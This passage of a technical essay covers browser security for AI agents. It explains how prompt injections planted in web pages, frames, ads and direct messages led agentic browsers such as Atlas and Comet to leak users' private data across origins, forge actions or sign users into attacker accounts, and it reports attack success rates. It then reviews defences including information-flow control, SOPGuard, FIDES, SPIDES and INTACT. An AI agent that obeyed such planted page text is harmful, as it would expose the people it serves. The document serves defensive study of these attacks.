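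*Site isolation* gives each website its own renderer process. The browser process tracks which site each renderer serves and restricts that renderer's access to other sites' cookies and data. A site is broader than an origin because it ignores the port and any subdomain. `shop.example` and `www.shop.example` may therefore share a process even though they have different origins. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, Chrome has isolated all sites by default on desktop since version 67, and on Android it has isolated sites that users log into since version 77.

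The operating system keeps the processes' memory apart, so no text on a page can weaken the separation. But agents usually run outside the isolated processes. In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues examined two open-source agentic browsers (which have a built-in agent that can read pages and often click, type and navigate) and seven browser extensions with similar abilities. They found a common design in which a privileged process takes the user's request, collects text from the renderers and exchanges messages with the model. This process has to work across sites because the user's tasks can involve more than one.

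In all nine products, an attacker who had already taken control of one renderer could misuse its connection to the agent. The main causes were ordinary programming omissions, such as failing to verify where a supposed user request came from. Lee and colleagues list several ordinary fixes, but these would not change the design. An uncompromised renderer would still pass its page's text to the agent, as intended, and the agent would still read that text alongside text from other sites.

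### A third way for data to move

In a conventional browser, either a script or a person moves data between origins. The browser checks the script's origin, but it trusts the person.

An agent has access similar to the user's. It can read one page and later type into another, and because it doesn't run as a script on either page, the browser has no pair of origins to compare. The user may not look at what the agent types. The same-origin policy left this route between pages open because only people could use it, apart from a few unusually privileged extensions.

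Frames show the change most clearly. A browser can safely display a bank's page inside an untrusted site's page if only the bank's customer reads it. But an agent often works from a screenshot, which includes content from every origin on the screen. The same-origin policy still stops the untrusted site's scripts from reading the framed page, and the agent doesn't violate it by reading that page in the screenshot.

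The same-origin policy bases its decisions on origins and does not restrain the browser itself or its user. Its guarantee depended on the browser not acting on the meaning of pages and on the user exercising some judgement about them. An agent in the browser acts on that meaning and may also take over the user's judgement.

### Seven browsers in early 2026

In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested how far this happens in the then-current versions of seven agentic browsers. They built simple web pages and questioned each agent by hand. The pages contained harmless facts, such as which animals a fictional Alice likes, so the answers showed which pages an agent had read. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested ChatGPT Atlas both with and without Agent Mode, the setting that lets it operate pages.

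| Product | Reads frames from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Types into a page on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | yes | no | yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | yes | with permission | yes, in Auto Browse mode |
| Claude for Chrome | yes | with permission | yes |
| Perplexity Comet | yes | no | yes, except passwords |
| ChatGPT Atlas, without Agent Mode | no | through chat memory | after switching to Agent Mode |
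| Brave Leo AI | no | with permission | no |
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | no | yes | no |
| Firefox AI Mode | no | no | no |

To steal data through its own page, an attacker needs an agent that can both read another origin and write something. The first four products in the table could do both. Edge freely read tabs from other origins but seemed unable to see frames at all. It also couldn't type into pages, so an attacker had no obvious way to get the information out through a page.

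Some of the restrictions in the table are part of the software's design, and others may come only from the model's behavior. Firefox composed a visible prompt that contained the outer page's text but left out the frames, so no injected sentence could have made the model reveal them. Lifting that restriction would require a software change. Atlas without Agent Mode sometimes included text from frames in its summaries in early trials, but consistently left it out in the main tests. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suspect that this restriction may come from the model, in which case a cleverer prompt might lift it.

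The full theft worked on Atlas in Agent Mode. In one version, a malicious page framed a page from another origin and obtained the framed page's contents. In the other, a malicious frame obtained the contents of the page around it. An advertisement on a webmail page could obtain the user's messages this way.

The first version works only if the agent follows the injected text. The sensitive page must also allow other sites to frame it, which many do not, and its cookie settings must let it load in the frame as the logged-in user would see it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner accept that, for these reasons, frames from other sites rarely contain secrets on the modern web. They are more concerned about the second version, where the secrets are on the main page and the attacker only has to get a frame onto it. Advertising networks routinely place third parties' frames on reputable pages.

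The same access could also let one site cause actions on another, for example by having the agent submit a form there. Claude for Chrome, which works as an extension, could also run new scripts inside any page or frame. The researchers used this ability to demonstrate such a forged action, though they gave the agent the instruction themselves.

The researchers did not find a working injection for Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome or Comet. All three refused when asked to do whatever a page instructed. The researchers made only simple attempts, however, and they point out that others regularly report new injections against these products. They established that nothing in the three designs would stop the flow once the model complied with an injection. Their tests were not meant to measure how often the model would comply.

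Chat memory can also carry information across origins, though more slowly. Near the end of the experiments, the researchers asked Comet which animals Alice likes, and it listed seven, drawn from different pages and past conversations. They point out that a false statement on a page could add to such a list without any prompt injection. A more serious example is a phishing site that imitates a bank and gives a false telephone number. The agent might recognise the site as fraudulent when it visits, but later forget where the number came from and give it to a user who asks how to call the bank. In the researchers' tests, Atlas confused the sources of remembered text even though nobody was trying to mislead it.

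### How often agents carry data across

Wang and colleagues measured how often an injection moves data between origins. Their benchmark, SOPBench, has ten kinds of *source* page with private information, including banking, e-mail, insurance and pharmacy accounts, and five kinds of *sink* page where that information might end up, imitating X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. That makes 50 pairings. They had GPT-5.4 generate most of the pages to avoid using anyone's real data or posting on real services.

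In each run, the user first asks the agent to do something on the source page that involves private data. The user then takes the agent to the sink page and gives it a harmless task, such as replying to a comment. The attacker has planted text on the sink page to try to make the agent write the private data into that page. On Google Forms the attacker may own the whole form, while on GitHub the attacker may only be able to post an issue or a comment.

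A run counts as a violation only if the data the agent writes exactly matches the data the attacker asked for. An agent that leaks half an address or a paraphrase of a medical record counts the same as one that leaks nothing, so the reported rates probably understate the leakage.

The study covered three open-source systems (VisualWebArena, SeeAct and BrowserOS) and two commercial browsers (Comet and Atlas). With hand-written injections, the open-source systems had violation rates from 0.03 to 1.00. Both extremes occurred in BrowserOS running GPT-5.4. Its rate was 0.03 when the source was a personnel portal and the sink was Reddit, and 1.00 for nine of the ten kinds of source when the sink was Google Forms. Averaged over all ten, its rate was about 0.20 for Reddit and 0.98 for Google Forms.

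The study doesn't explain this difference, but the task may be the reason. Filling in a form normally means supplying personal details, so a request for them fits the agent's task, whereas a Reddit comment that required somebody's job application would be strange. If that is right, the model's resistance depends on how unusual the request looks, and an attacker can choose a setting in which it looks normal. Attackers can also refine the wording. When Wang and colleagues had another model improve the injections through repeated trials, the average for Reddit rose from 0.20 to just over 0.5.

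The evidence for the commercial browsers is thinner because a person had to operate each one by hand. The researchers ran each pairing only three times, compared with 100 times for the open-source systems, so the figures for single pairings mean little. If every pairing had a true violation rate of two thirds, about one in 27 would show no violations in three runs, or around two of the 50 pairings. Atlas, running GPT-5.5, had exactly two. The totals are more informative. Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 92 of 150. Neither browser was tested with the refined injections.

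In one part of the study, which involved no attacker, Wang and colleagues put a page containing private data in a frame on another page. They then gave BrowserOS an ordinary request, such as summarising the whole page and writing the summary in a text box on it. With all three models tested, the agent copied private data from the frame into the outer page every time.

That figure reflects the set-up more than the models' judgement. The user asked for a summary of everything on the page, which included the frame, and the agent followed the instruction. A careful human assistant might have done the same. But once the summary is in the text box, the outer page's scripts can read it, even though the policy forbids them to read the frame directly. Many sensitive pages block other sites from framing them, so this situation may not arise often.

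When the agent visited the two pages one after the other, and the sink page contained no injection, Wang and colleagues observed no violations. The private data was still in the agent's history, so its presence there was not enough to cause a leak, at least in these tasks. The agent leaked the data in response to the user's own request in the framed case and to the attacker's text in the others.

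Injection detectors can't help in the framed case, and even on pages with an injection, none of the five in the study was accurate enough. The better ones missed almost no injections but also flagged many harmless pages. WebSentinel, for example, flagged 6% of the clean GitHub pages and 44% of the clean Google Forms.

### The parallel with older web attacks

The security firm Trail of Bits argues in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* that agentic browsers have revived cross-site scripting and request forgery, which took years to bring under control on the web. Its researchers attacked several products but don't name them because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure.

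Their threat model has four trust zones: the agent's chat context, the outside servers that run the model, the websites that the user visits (each origin being a zone of its own), and the rest of the internet. Every tool that an agent has moves data between some of these. The researchers distinguish four classes of violation:

- INJECTION: untrusted material enters the chat context.
- CTX_IN: private data from a website enters the chat context, and from there may go to the company that runs the model.
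- REV_CTX_IN: the agent uses something in its context to change the user's state on a website or in the browser, for instance by logging the user in.
- CTX_OUT: data from the context leaves in an outgoing request.

An injection alone can make the agent tell the user something false. Trail of Bits compares this to reflected cross-site scripting, in which a malicious link makes a trustworthy site show an attacker's content. If the attacker also has a way to get data out, the conversation can leak. If the agent can also access websites where the user is logged in, data from those sites can leak too. Trail of Bits compares this last combination to request forgery, because the agent follows the attacker's instructions but sends requests with the user's cookies.

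The comparison with classical request forgery arguably understates the risk from an agent. In classical request forgery, the same-origin policy stops the attacker's page from reading the reply, but an agent reads the reply and can pass it on to the attacker.

Trail of Bits also showed an attack that involves only one website. An attacker sent a direct message on Instagram, the user asked the agent to summarise the page, and the agent collected contact names or pieces of other messages for the attacker. Trail of Bits compares this with persistent cross-site scripting, in which the site itself stores the hostile content. The hostile text and the private data had the same origin, so even a perfectly enforced same-origin policy would have allowed the agent to read them together.

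REV_CTX_IN has less obvious consequences. In one demonstration, the agent silently logged the user into an account that the attacker controlled. Nothing leaked at that moment, but the user might later enter private information there, thinking the account was theirs.

### Newer models and the vendors' replies

The most recent model in the SOPBench tests was GPT-5.5, and developers have reported lower injection rates for later models. OpenAI reported a rate of 3.77% for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, far below any rate SOPBench found for Atlas, but the two tests differ too much to compare directly.

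*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran browser agents with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and three other recent models. It deliberately assumed the worst case, in which an adversary could dictate a model's reply whenever untrusted text reached that model. The attack rates therefore measure the security of the software around the models, not how easy the models are to fool.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner told all the vendors about their findings more than 60 days before publication, and received thoughtful replies from Brave, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. The University of Washington later reported that Perplexity had also declined it and that Anthropic and Firefox had not responded.

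OpenAI's reason shows that it treats the model's resistance to injection as the defence, so a report without an injection doesn't demonstrate a break. The researchers consider the missing boundary to be the flaw, and would want it fixed even when nobody has a working injection.

Some products limit what the agent can reach. Anthropic blocks Claude for Chrome from certain sensitive sites, such as banks. Google restricts Chrome's agent to a set of origins related to the task, although Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how Chrome decides what is related. The University of Washington reports no clear way to solve the problem without reducing what the browsers can do. Firefox AI Mode, the safest browser it examined, could also do the least. On their project page, Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise particular caution with Claude for Chrome because it can run scripts in pages, and describe Brave,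 Edge and Firefox as more limited but more secure.

### Is the agent a program or the user?

A defender of these browsers could reply that they don't violate the same-origin policy. The policy restricts scripts but has always let people copy data between sites, and an agent copies data because a person asked it to. Zverev and colleagues agree with much of this. In their example, a shopper wants laptop specifications from several retailers copied into a note-taking app. The task consists of moving data between origins, and nobody would want the browser to forbid it. Of the 56 ordinary tasks in their benchmark, 22 required moving data between origins at least once.

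The defender could also point to fraud. If a caller persuades someone to paste a bank account number into a stranger's form, nobody says the same-origin policy has failed. Kohlbrenner himself, quoted by the University of Washington, says attacks on agents are to some extent "the same attacks you would do against a human". The defender could then ask why it should count as a violation when the victim is the user's agent.

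One answer is that the user has authorised a task, and the agent's action may not be part of it. Wang and colleagues exempt manual flows because the person knows about and agrees to the transfer. Someone who asks for help with a Reddit comment has not agreed to publish their insurance details in it. The framed page is a harder case because the user did ask for a summary of everything. Wang and colleagues count it as a violation because the user never explicitly asked to move data across origins, but a user who had noticed the frame might have been happy with the result.

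A better answer, drawn from the policy's history, is that it matters who prompted the action. Web standards call the browser itself a "user agent", so acting for the user has never exempted software from the policy. Barth notes that browsers also "undertake actions on behalf of remote parties", as when they run a site's script, and presents the policy as the limit on those actions. The laptop shopper's agent acts for the shopper when it copies a specification, but if it copies an account number because an advertisement contained an instruction to do so, it acts for the advertiser with the shopper's access, like Hardy's compiler.

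The defender is right about the rule, since the attacks described above can work even when the browser compares every origin correctly. But the defender overlooks that users can no longer open an untrusted page and be confident that it won't affect the bank's page. W3C gives that confidence as the purpose of the policy.

Classifying the agent as a program suggests extending the origin rule to everything it writes, as Trail of Bits recommends. Zverev and colleagues object that this is unnecessary, because it would stop the laptop shopper or interrupt them with approval requests, and insufficient, because private data can leak within a single origin, as in the Instagram case. In their worst-case tests, between 53% and 73% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, a system by Wang's group that asks the user before data crosses origins.

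But if the agent counts as the user, the browser has no reason to check it. Zverev and colleagues avoid the choice by asking whether untrusted text could have influenced each action and whether the recipient may see the data. The browser can't answer either question from an address. On the shop's own page, the price of the kettle, a stranger's review and the shopper's saved card number all have the same origin, and only the shop knows which is which.

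## Tracking where data came from

An origin is one label for a whole website. *Information-flow control* labels smaller pieces of data, tracks them through a program and restricts where they may end up. On a shopping site, the shop's price, a stranger's review and a saved card number could then carry three different labels, even though they share an origin.

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) set out the standard model of information flow. Access control restricts which files a program may open, but not what the program does with their contents. A program that may read a secret file and write to a public one can therefore copy the secret across without breaking any rule. Denning looked for restrictions that would prevent this and be easy for a system to check.

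### Denning's lattice

In the model, every object, such as a file or a variable, has a security class, or label. A flow relation, written →, states which labels' data may flow to which others. A combining operator, ⊕, gives the label of anything that a program computes from several inputs. Suppose a program computes a value from objects $a_1$ to $a_n$ and tries to write it to object $b$. If $\ell(x)$ is the label of $x$, the system allows the write only if

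$$\ell(a_1) \oplus \cdots \oplus \ell(a_n) \to \ell(b)$$

One of Denning's examples is a database of medical, financial and criminal records. Each label is a set of these categories, and ⊕ takes the union of two labels. A report that draws on someone's medical and financial records is labeled with both categories, so it may go only to a place whose label includes both.

Labels ordered in this way form a *lattice*, in which any two labels have a lowest label above both. The flow relation is also transitive, so if data may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may flow from A to C. A system that checks each step separately therefore also checks every sequence of steps.

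The combining operator ignores what the program does with its inputs. The result gets the same label whether the program adds two numbers, returns the larger or throws one away, because the rule assumes that the output may depend on every input.

This caution matters because information can move without any copying. Suppose b starts at 1 and a program runs the instruction "if a is 0, set b to 0". If b is still 1 afterwards, anyone who looks at it learns that a was not 0, even though the program wrote nothing. Denning calls this an implicit flow. Some early systems covered such flows by treating the whole program as a black box with its own label. The program $p$ could read from $a$ only if $\ell(a) \to \ell(p)$, and write to $b$ only if $\ell(p) \to \ell(b)$. Whatever the program did internally, information from $a$ could reach $b$ only if the flow relation permitted it.

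A language model can be in that box. Even if it understands every word it reads, or hostile text fools it completely, the label on its output stays the same. Information-flow control depends on accurate labels and a check that the model cannot get around, whereas the same-origin policy depended on a browser that did not act on the meaning of pages.

### A bank page, a forum page and a reply

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the model to agents, using labels with two parts. The integrity part is either trusted or untrusted, and a single untrusted input makes the output untrusted. The confidentiality part lists who may read the data. When the agent combines two inputs, only readers on both lists may read the result. This list shrinks where Denning's set of categories grew, but in both models a label can only become stricter.

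A user might ask an agent to check last month's spending on their bank's website, read a forum thread about budgeting apps and reply to it.

| Step | Label on the data | Label on the agent's context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | trusted; anyone may read | trusted; anyone |
| 1. The agent reads the bank page | trusted; user and bank | trusted; user and bank |
| 2. The agent reads the forum page | untrusted; anyone | untrusted; user and bank |
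| 3. The agent tries to post a reply | untrusted; user and bank | the monitor refuses |

The monitor blocks the reply because some of the forum's readers are not on the list. It would block the reply even if it only thanked someone for recommending an app. It would also block a reply that reworded the user's balance or translated it into another language, which a filter for account details might miss.

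If the agent posted its reply before it opened the bank page, the confidentiality rule would allow it. But a second rule from Costa and colleagues permits consequential actions, such as sending a message, only when the context is trusted. The forum page has made the context untrusted, so this rule still blocks the reply. Without this rule, text planted in the thread couldn't leak the user's spending, but it could make the agent post advertisements in the user's name.

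The protection has gaps. Costa and colleagues restrict the data an agent puts into a tool call, but not what an observer could infer from the order of the agent's calls. They judged that closing this gap would be too restrictive, because an agent that had read something secret could then use almost no tools with publicly visible effects. By default, they also treat the agent's answer to its user as harmless, so the forum thread could still make the agent tell the user something false.

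### Why labels accumulate

Suppose the agent now opens a page on a pharmacy's website that only the user and the pharmacy may read. Only the user may read both this page and the bank's data, so the agent may not send its output to anyone else. It can't even type the user's account number into the bank's transfer form, although the number came from the bank. As the agent reads more, almost every write becomes forbidden.

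This is less of a problem in conventional programs. Denning proposed a compiler that works out which variables feed into each result, so a value computed from two variables gets only those two variables' labels. No such analysis exists for a language model, which processes its whole context together. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls separating the sources inside a model an open research challenge.

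Running the model again can get around the problem. Costa and colleagues describe another group's method that estimates which messages influenced an answer, then regenerates the answer from those messages alone. The new answer can have a more permissive label because the model's input excluded the other messages.

Starting a fresh context for each task would also help, but many useful tasks combine sources. For example, an agent checking a pharmacy bill against a bank statement needs both pages in the same context.

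### Declassification and endorsement

Practical systems therefore allow deliberate exceptions. *Declassification* releases data to readers its label excludes, as when a user decides to tell the forum how much they spent on food. *Endorsement* treats untrusted data as trusted, for instance after someone has checked an invoice by phone.

Each exception gives up the guarantee at one point, so it matters who decides to make it. If the agent could declassify data whenever it saw fit, injected text could cause a leak just by changing the agent's judgement. *Robust declassification* prevents this by allowing a release only when no untrusted data could have influenced the decision. For example, an agent that has read only the bank page and the user's request may post the user's spending if asked to, but not after it has also read the forum thread.

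The designs for agents differ mainly in where labels come from, how they keep labels from accumulating and who approves exceptions.

### Counting the origins in a session

Trail of Bits proposed a rule that keeps a list of origins for each chat session. Every page that a tool loads and every file that the user attaches adds an entry. What the agent may do depends on the length of the list:

- With no origins on the list, the agent may send requests anywhere.
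- With one, it may send requests only to that origin.
- With several, it may send none, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model's output.

This is the sealed box with very coarse labels. It requires nothing from websites or the model, and a few lines of code could enforce it. Trail of Bits treats a web search as a source with many origins and would allow a search only while the list is empty.

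Taken literally, the rule forbids an agent from sending requests to any site other than the first one it opens. An agent that had read a recipe could not then search another site for one of the ingredients. The rule also only partly prevents the Instagram attack, since an injected message could still make the agent send private details to someone through Instagram.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the looser design Google chose for Chrome. For each task, a gating function decides which origins are relevant and sorts them into two sets. The agent may read pages from read-only origins, and on read-writable origins it may also click and type. The browser doesn't send the model the content of frames from any other origin. If the task is to fill a supermarket basket with ingredients from a recipe site, the recipe site can be read-only. Text planted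 there might influence what goes into the basket, but the agent can't type the user's address into the recipe site.

Chrome doesn't track where data came from within the sets, so anything the agent has read may go to any read-writable origin. In the earlier example, the user's task involves both the bank and the forum, and the agent has to post on the forum, so the sets would allow the spending figures to go there. The sets protect the many sites unrelated to the task.

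The gating function must judge relevance from a request in ordinary language, so it understands content too. Google addresses this by keeping untrusted web pages away from it. When the agent tries to open a new site, a variant of the action-checking model decides whether the site is relevant. A fixed check also allows the model to generate only known public web addresses, because an address can carry private data.

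According to Parker, the first version Google shipped tracked only the read-writable set, so it did not yet have the separate limit on reading. This may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found a few weeks later that Chrome's agent could read frames from other origins.

### Letting the model name its sources

SOPGuard, by Wang and colleagues, tracks individual pieces of data. It has five components:

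1. A label database stores each piece of data with its origins and a list of the earlier pieces that it came from.
2. Labelling adds an entry whenever the agent reads a page.
3. Label propagation adds an entry when the agent produces something new, such as an average of figures from two sites.
4. Detection compares the origins of any text that the agent is about to write with the origin of the page that would receive it.
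5. User confirmation stops the write if they differ, shows the user the origins involved and waits for approval.

SOPGuard, built into the open-source browser BrowserOS, reduced the violation rate on SOPBench to 0.00, with and without an attacker. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, and Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in how many the agent completed. SOPGuard reached the 0.00 rate by detecting potential violations and pausing to ask the user, so in practice the protection also depends on the user's answer. Wang and colleagues argue that approval turns an automated flow into a manual one, which the same-origin policy has always allowed.

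Label propagation is the weak point. Labeling every output with the origins of everything in the history would raise many false alarms, as when an agent reads one site and later does an unrelated job on another. SOPGuard instead has the agent's own model identify which parts of the history it used. Wang and colleagues compared the model's answers with labels from human annotators, scoring each pair of sets by the size of their overlap divided by the size of their union. With GPT-5.4 and o3, the average score was at least 0.955 for data from two to ten origins. Labeling outputs with every origin in the history scored consistently low.

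These scores are good for a model that isn't being manipulated, but the model that records the sources has also read the untrusted pages. Denning's argument worked because the label did not depend on the program's behaviour. Here, an injected sentence could try to persuade the model to leave a source off the list, and a wrong list would let the write through unchallenged. SOPGuard's detection step is ordinary code, but it depends on the judgement of a model that reads text the attacker can write.

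### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, keeps the cautious rule for labels but is designed to avoid triggering it. When a tool returns data that would make the context's label stricter, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.

If a user asks the agent to send their three latest e-mails to a colleague, for example, the planner calls the mail tool and receives a placeholder instead of the messages. It then calls the messaging tool with the colleague's name and the placeholder. FIDES inserts the real text only after the planner has chosen the tool and recipient. A sentence hidden in one of the e-mails therefore cannot influence whom the agent writes to, although it does reach the colleague. The policy requires the choice of tool and recipient to be trusted, but can accept an untrusted message body.

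A model has to read the e-mails to summarize them, so FIDES gives them to a separate, quarantined model with no tools and stores that model's output in another variable. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces this arrangement to the dual-LLM pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023, and names CaMeL as another system that uses it.

The arrangement fails when the plan depends on the hidden text. An agent asked to complete today's tasks from a to-do list can't choose its tools until it knows what the tasks are. It can either reveal the variable, which puts the context under stricter rules from then on, or ask the quarantined model a question that allows only certain forms of answer. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit and a choice among eight options carries three, which is too little to hold an injected instruction. FIDES records the form of the answer in the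 label, so a policy can endorse a yes or a no and reject free text.

A one-bit answer can still cause harm if it decides whether to pay an invoice. The label records the form of an answer but not how many answers the planner has used, so a policy that limits the total would have to count them separately. Zverev and colleagues tested a related defence, Untrusted Content Masking (UCM), in which the quarantined model may return short answers such as numbers to the planner. UCM stopped every attack that relied on injected instructions, but between 43% and 63% of the attacks that only supplied misleading data succeeded, depending on the model. There were only six such scenarios, so the exact percentages mean little, but the successful attacks show that an answer in a restricted form can still be false.

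FIDES with suitable policies stopped every injection on the AgentDojo tasks. With its policy checks on, it completed 8% more tasks than a simple labelled planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used the reasoning model o1. Costa and colleagues also turned the checks off to measure the effect of hiding data alone. FIDES then completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the simple planner, and attacks succeeded against both. The security therefore comes from the policy checks, and hiding data helps FIDES complete more tasks while those checks are on.

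### Labels inside a page

FIDES relies on tools that return labelled data. A mail tool can take labels from a message's sender and recipients, but a web page arrives with little more than an address. SPIDES, which Zverev and colleagues published in October 2026, gets the labels from the websites. The user keeps a list of origins whose operators they trust, and those operators mark parts of their pages with an integrity label and a list of permitted readers. SPIDES treats everything from other origins as untrusted and public.

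On the kettle page, the shop would mark the price as trusted and public, the review as untrusted and public, and the saved card number as trusted but readable only by the user and the shop. The planner receives the price and two placeholders. It can enter the card number into the shop's checkout without having the number in its context, because the shop is an allowed reader, and it can press the "buy" button because nothing untrusted has entered its context.

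If the user wants the kettle with the best reviews, the planner has to reveal the reviews, which makes the context untrusted. SPIDES then asks the user to approve the purchase before the agent presses "buy".

A browser tool for clicking may open a link or delete an account. In SPIDES, Zverev and colleagues therefore treat any click, navigation or form submission on a trusted origin as consequential, since the user may be logged in there, and require a trusted context for it. Typing without submitting requires either a trusted context or a destination that is allowed to read the data, which is a form of robust declassification. The agent can always look at pages but is never allowed to run its own scripts in them.

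The tests used a set of 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They included two cases that separate SPIDES from a rule based on origins:

- To check a discount, the agent had to carry a product's name from one site to another. SOPGuard asked the user for approval in all 25 runs, 33 times in total. SPIDES asked for none in 21 of its 25 runs.
- A private message on a social network told the agent to copy the user's recovery e-mail address into their public profile on the same network. SOPGuard asked nothing, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. SPIDES stopped it every time. Both places had the same origin, so SPIDES let the agent type the address, but it did not let an agent with an untrusted context press the button to save the profile.

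Across all five models, no attack succeeded against SPIDES, even though the attacker could dictate the models' replies to untrusted text. The design ensures this as long as the labels are correct, as they were in the tests. SPIDES completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the ordinary tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it completed about 86% on average, compared with about 91% for an unprotected agent. With Claude Opus 5.5, SPIDES did better than the unprotected agent, partly because hiding credentials and phishing messages kept the provider's safety filters from blocking the work. SPIDES roughly doubled the estimated cost of a task.

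Getting websites to supply the labels may be harder than enforcing them. Zverev and colleagues compare labelling to providing accessibility information for screen readers, which many sites already do. Iqbal is sceptical because sites are slow to adopt even established security measures, and because advertisers and other third parties add content to pages while they load, sometimes without the site owner knowing what it is. Iqbal also points to tests of UCM in which a single mislabelled element raised the attack success rate from 0% to 6%.

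### One element at a time

INTACT, Iqbal's design from October 2026, works out the source of each part of a page without help from websites. It records which script created or changed each part.

A browser doesn't normally keep this record. When an advertiser's script adds a button to a shop's page, the browser gives the button the shop's origin. Iqbal crawled 1,270 popular websites and found that browsers attribute 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself. On an average page, the browser attributed 10% of the elements to third parties, while INTACT attributed 22.7% to them. INTACT identifies parties by domain name, so it counts a shop's separate image domain as a third party, and the 58.7% probably includes some of the sites' own content. Even so, a label based on origin alone can lead a browser to treat a lot of material as the site's own when the site's owner never wrote it. Chrome's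 practice of hiding unrelated frames doesn't affect such material, because it isn't in a frame.

INTACT also prevents most of the mixing that makes labels accumulate. It splits the page into chunks, picks the chunk that seems most relevant and gives the model one element from it at a time. The model also receives the user's request and a short log of earlier steps, which contains no text from other elements. It decides whether the task needs the current element and, if so, whether to click, type or select. Ordinary code then applies that action to the element, but only if that kind of element permits it.

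Instructions in the kettle review therefore can't make the model click "buy". While the model is reading the review, it can act only on that text, which contains nothing to click, and it no longer sees the review by the time it reaches the button.

Iqbal inserted attacks into copies of 1,091 real pages and told the model to obey any instruction it found, so the results don't depend on the model's ability to resist attacks. A conventional planner, which reads the whole page at once, followed the attack in 73.1% of cases. With INTACT, 12.8% of attacks got past the planner, but these could only trigger a request for the user's consent, which INTACT requires before acting on any third-party element.

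Most of the attacks that got through used the attacker's own element as bait, such as a "continue" button that looked like the next step of a form. These attacks got through in 132 of 546 cases, compared with 8 of 545 for attacks that told the agent to act on some other element. In those eight cases, the planner proposed clicking the attacker's note itself, a click that the surrounding code would have rejected.

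Isolation prevents the planner from comparing elements, so it would struggle to find the cheapest of ten kettles. Iqbal reports that isolation disrupted 3.7% of tasks. This figure counts the 40 of 1,091 tasks for which a language model acting as judge approved only the conventional plan. The judge approved only INTACT's plan for ten tasks. Nobody carried out the plans, and the judge could not reach a decision on about a third of them. Of the rest, it approved 92% of the conventional plans and 85% of INTACT's, so the true loss may be larger than 3.7%.

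Planning also took a median of 83 seconds, compared with 2.5 for the conventional planner. Iqbal estimates that running the steps in parallel would cut this to about 12.5 seconds. INTACT trusts whatever the site itself delivers. It also plans for a single page, so it doesn't address attacks that span several pages.

### What each design asks of the user

| Design | How it determines the source of data | When it asks the user |
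|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits' rule | lists every origin in the session | never; it refuses |
| Chrome's origin sets | limits which origins the agent may use, without tracking data between them | before sensitive sites, password sign-ins, purchases and messages |
| SOPGuard | asks the agent's model | before data goes to a different origin |
| FIDES | combines the labels of everything in the context | never; it refuses |
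| SPIDES | combines the labels that websites supply | before an action that breaks its integrity or confidentiality rules |
| INTACT | records which script made each element | before acting on a third party's element |

The stricter designs ask the user fewer questions because they refuse more often. Whether Chrome asks depends mostly on the kind of action the agent is about to take, not on what the agent has read. Chrome checks for sensitive sites using a fixed list. For purchases and messages, software has to recognise that an action is important, so Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause".

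In the tests by Zverev and colleagues, SOPGuard needed an average of 0.22 user approvals per completed task, against 1.84 for SPIDES. It needed fewer because it ignores everything that happens within one origin. When the researchers held all the defences to the security standard of SPIDES and allowed at most eight approvals per task, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard with every model. INTACT would have interrupted the user on 112 of its 1,091 ordinary tasks, 58 of them because of a cookie banner or similar consent dialog.

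People tire of frequent questions and start to approve without reading. The content of the question also matters. SOPGuard has the user decide whether data may go from one site to another, which they can often judge from the task. In the kettle case, SPIDES in effect has the user decide whether to go ahead with a purchase that a stranger's text may have influenced. Zverev and colleagues assumed an ideal user who can always tell a safe request from an unsafe one, but a real shopper would have to read the reviews they had asked the agent to read for them.

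## Content security policy and lists of permitted destinations

The same-origin policy lets a page load scripts and images from almost anywhere, and a script from another site runs with the full authority of the page that loads it. A *content security policy* (CSP) lets a site's owner restrict these sources. The server sends the browser a list of permitted sources in a response header, and the browser blocks all others. Engineers designed CSP to block injected scripts, but companies that run AI assistants now also use it to stop a manipulated model from sending out private data.

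### Reading a policy

The kettle shop might send this one:

```
Content-Security-Policy:
  default-src 'self';
  script-src 'self' https://scripts.example;
  img-src 'self' https://images.example;
  connect-src 'self';
  object-src 'none';
  frame-ancestors 'none'
```

- `default-src 'self'` covers any type of content without a line of its own, such as fonts. The browser may load it only from the shop's own origin.
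- `script-src` permits scripts from the shop and one outside host.
- `img-src` permits images from the shop and a different outside host.
- `connect-src 'self'` means that scripts on the page may open connections only to the shop.
- `object-src 'none'` forbids plug-in content such as Flash, which could also run scripts.
- `frame-ancestors 'none'` stops any site from showing the page in a frame.

Once a policy restricts scripts, the browser also blocks any script written directly into the page, because it can't distinguish the site's own scripts from those an attacker inserted. A site can lift this restriction with the keyword `unsafe-inline`, but that removes most of the protection.

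A host allowlist permits everything that a listed host serves. CSP also offers two ways to approve scripts individually. A *nonce* is a random value that the server generates for each response and puts both in the header and on every approved script. An attacker who inserts a script can't guess the value, so the browser won't run the script. A *hash* is a fingerprint of a script's exact text, which the browser recomputes and compares with the one in the policy. This check depends on the script's content, but it only tests whether the text is identical to what the developer approved, so the browser doesn't need to understand it.

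### Ineffective policies before agents

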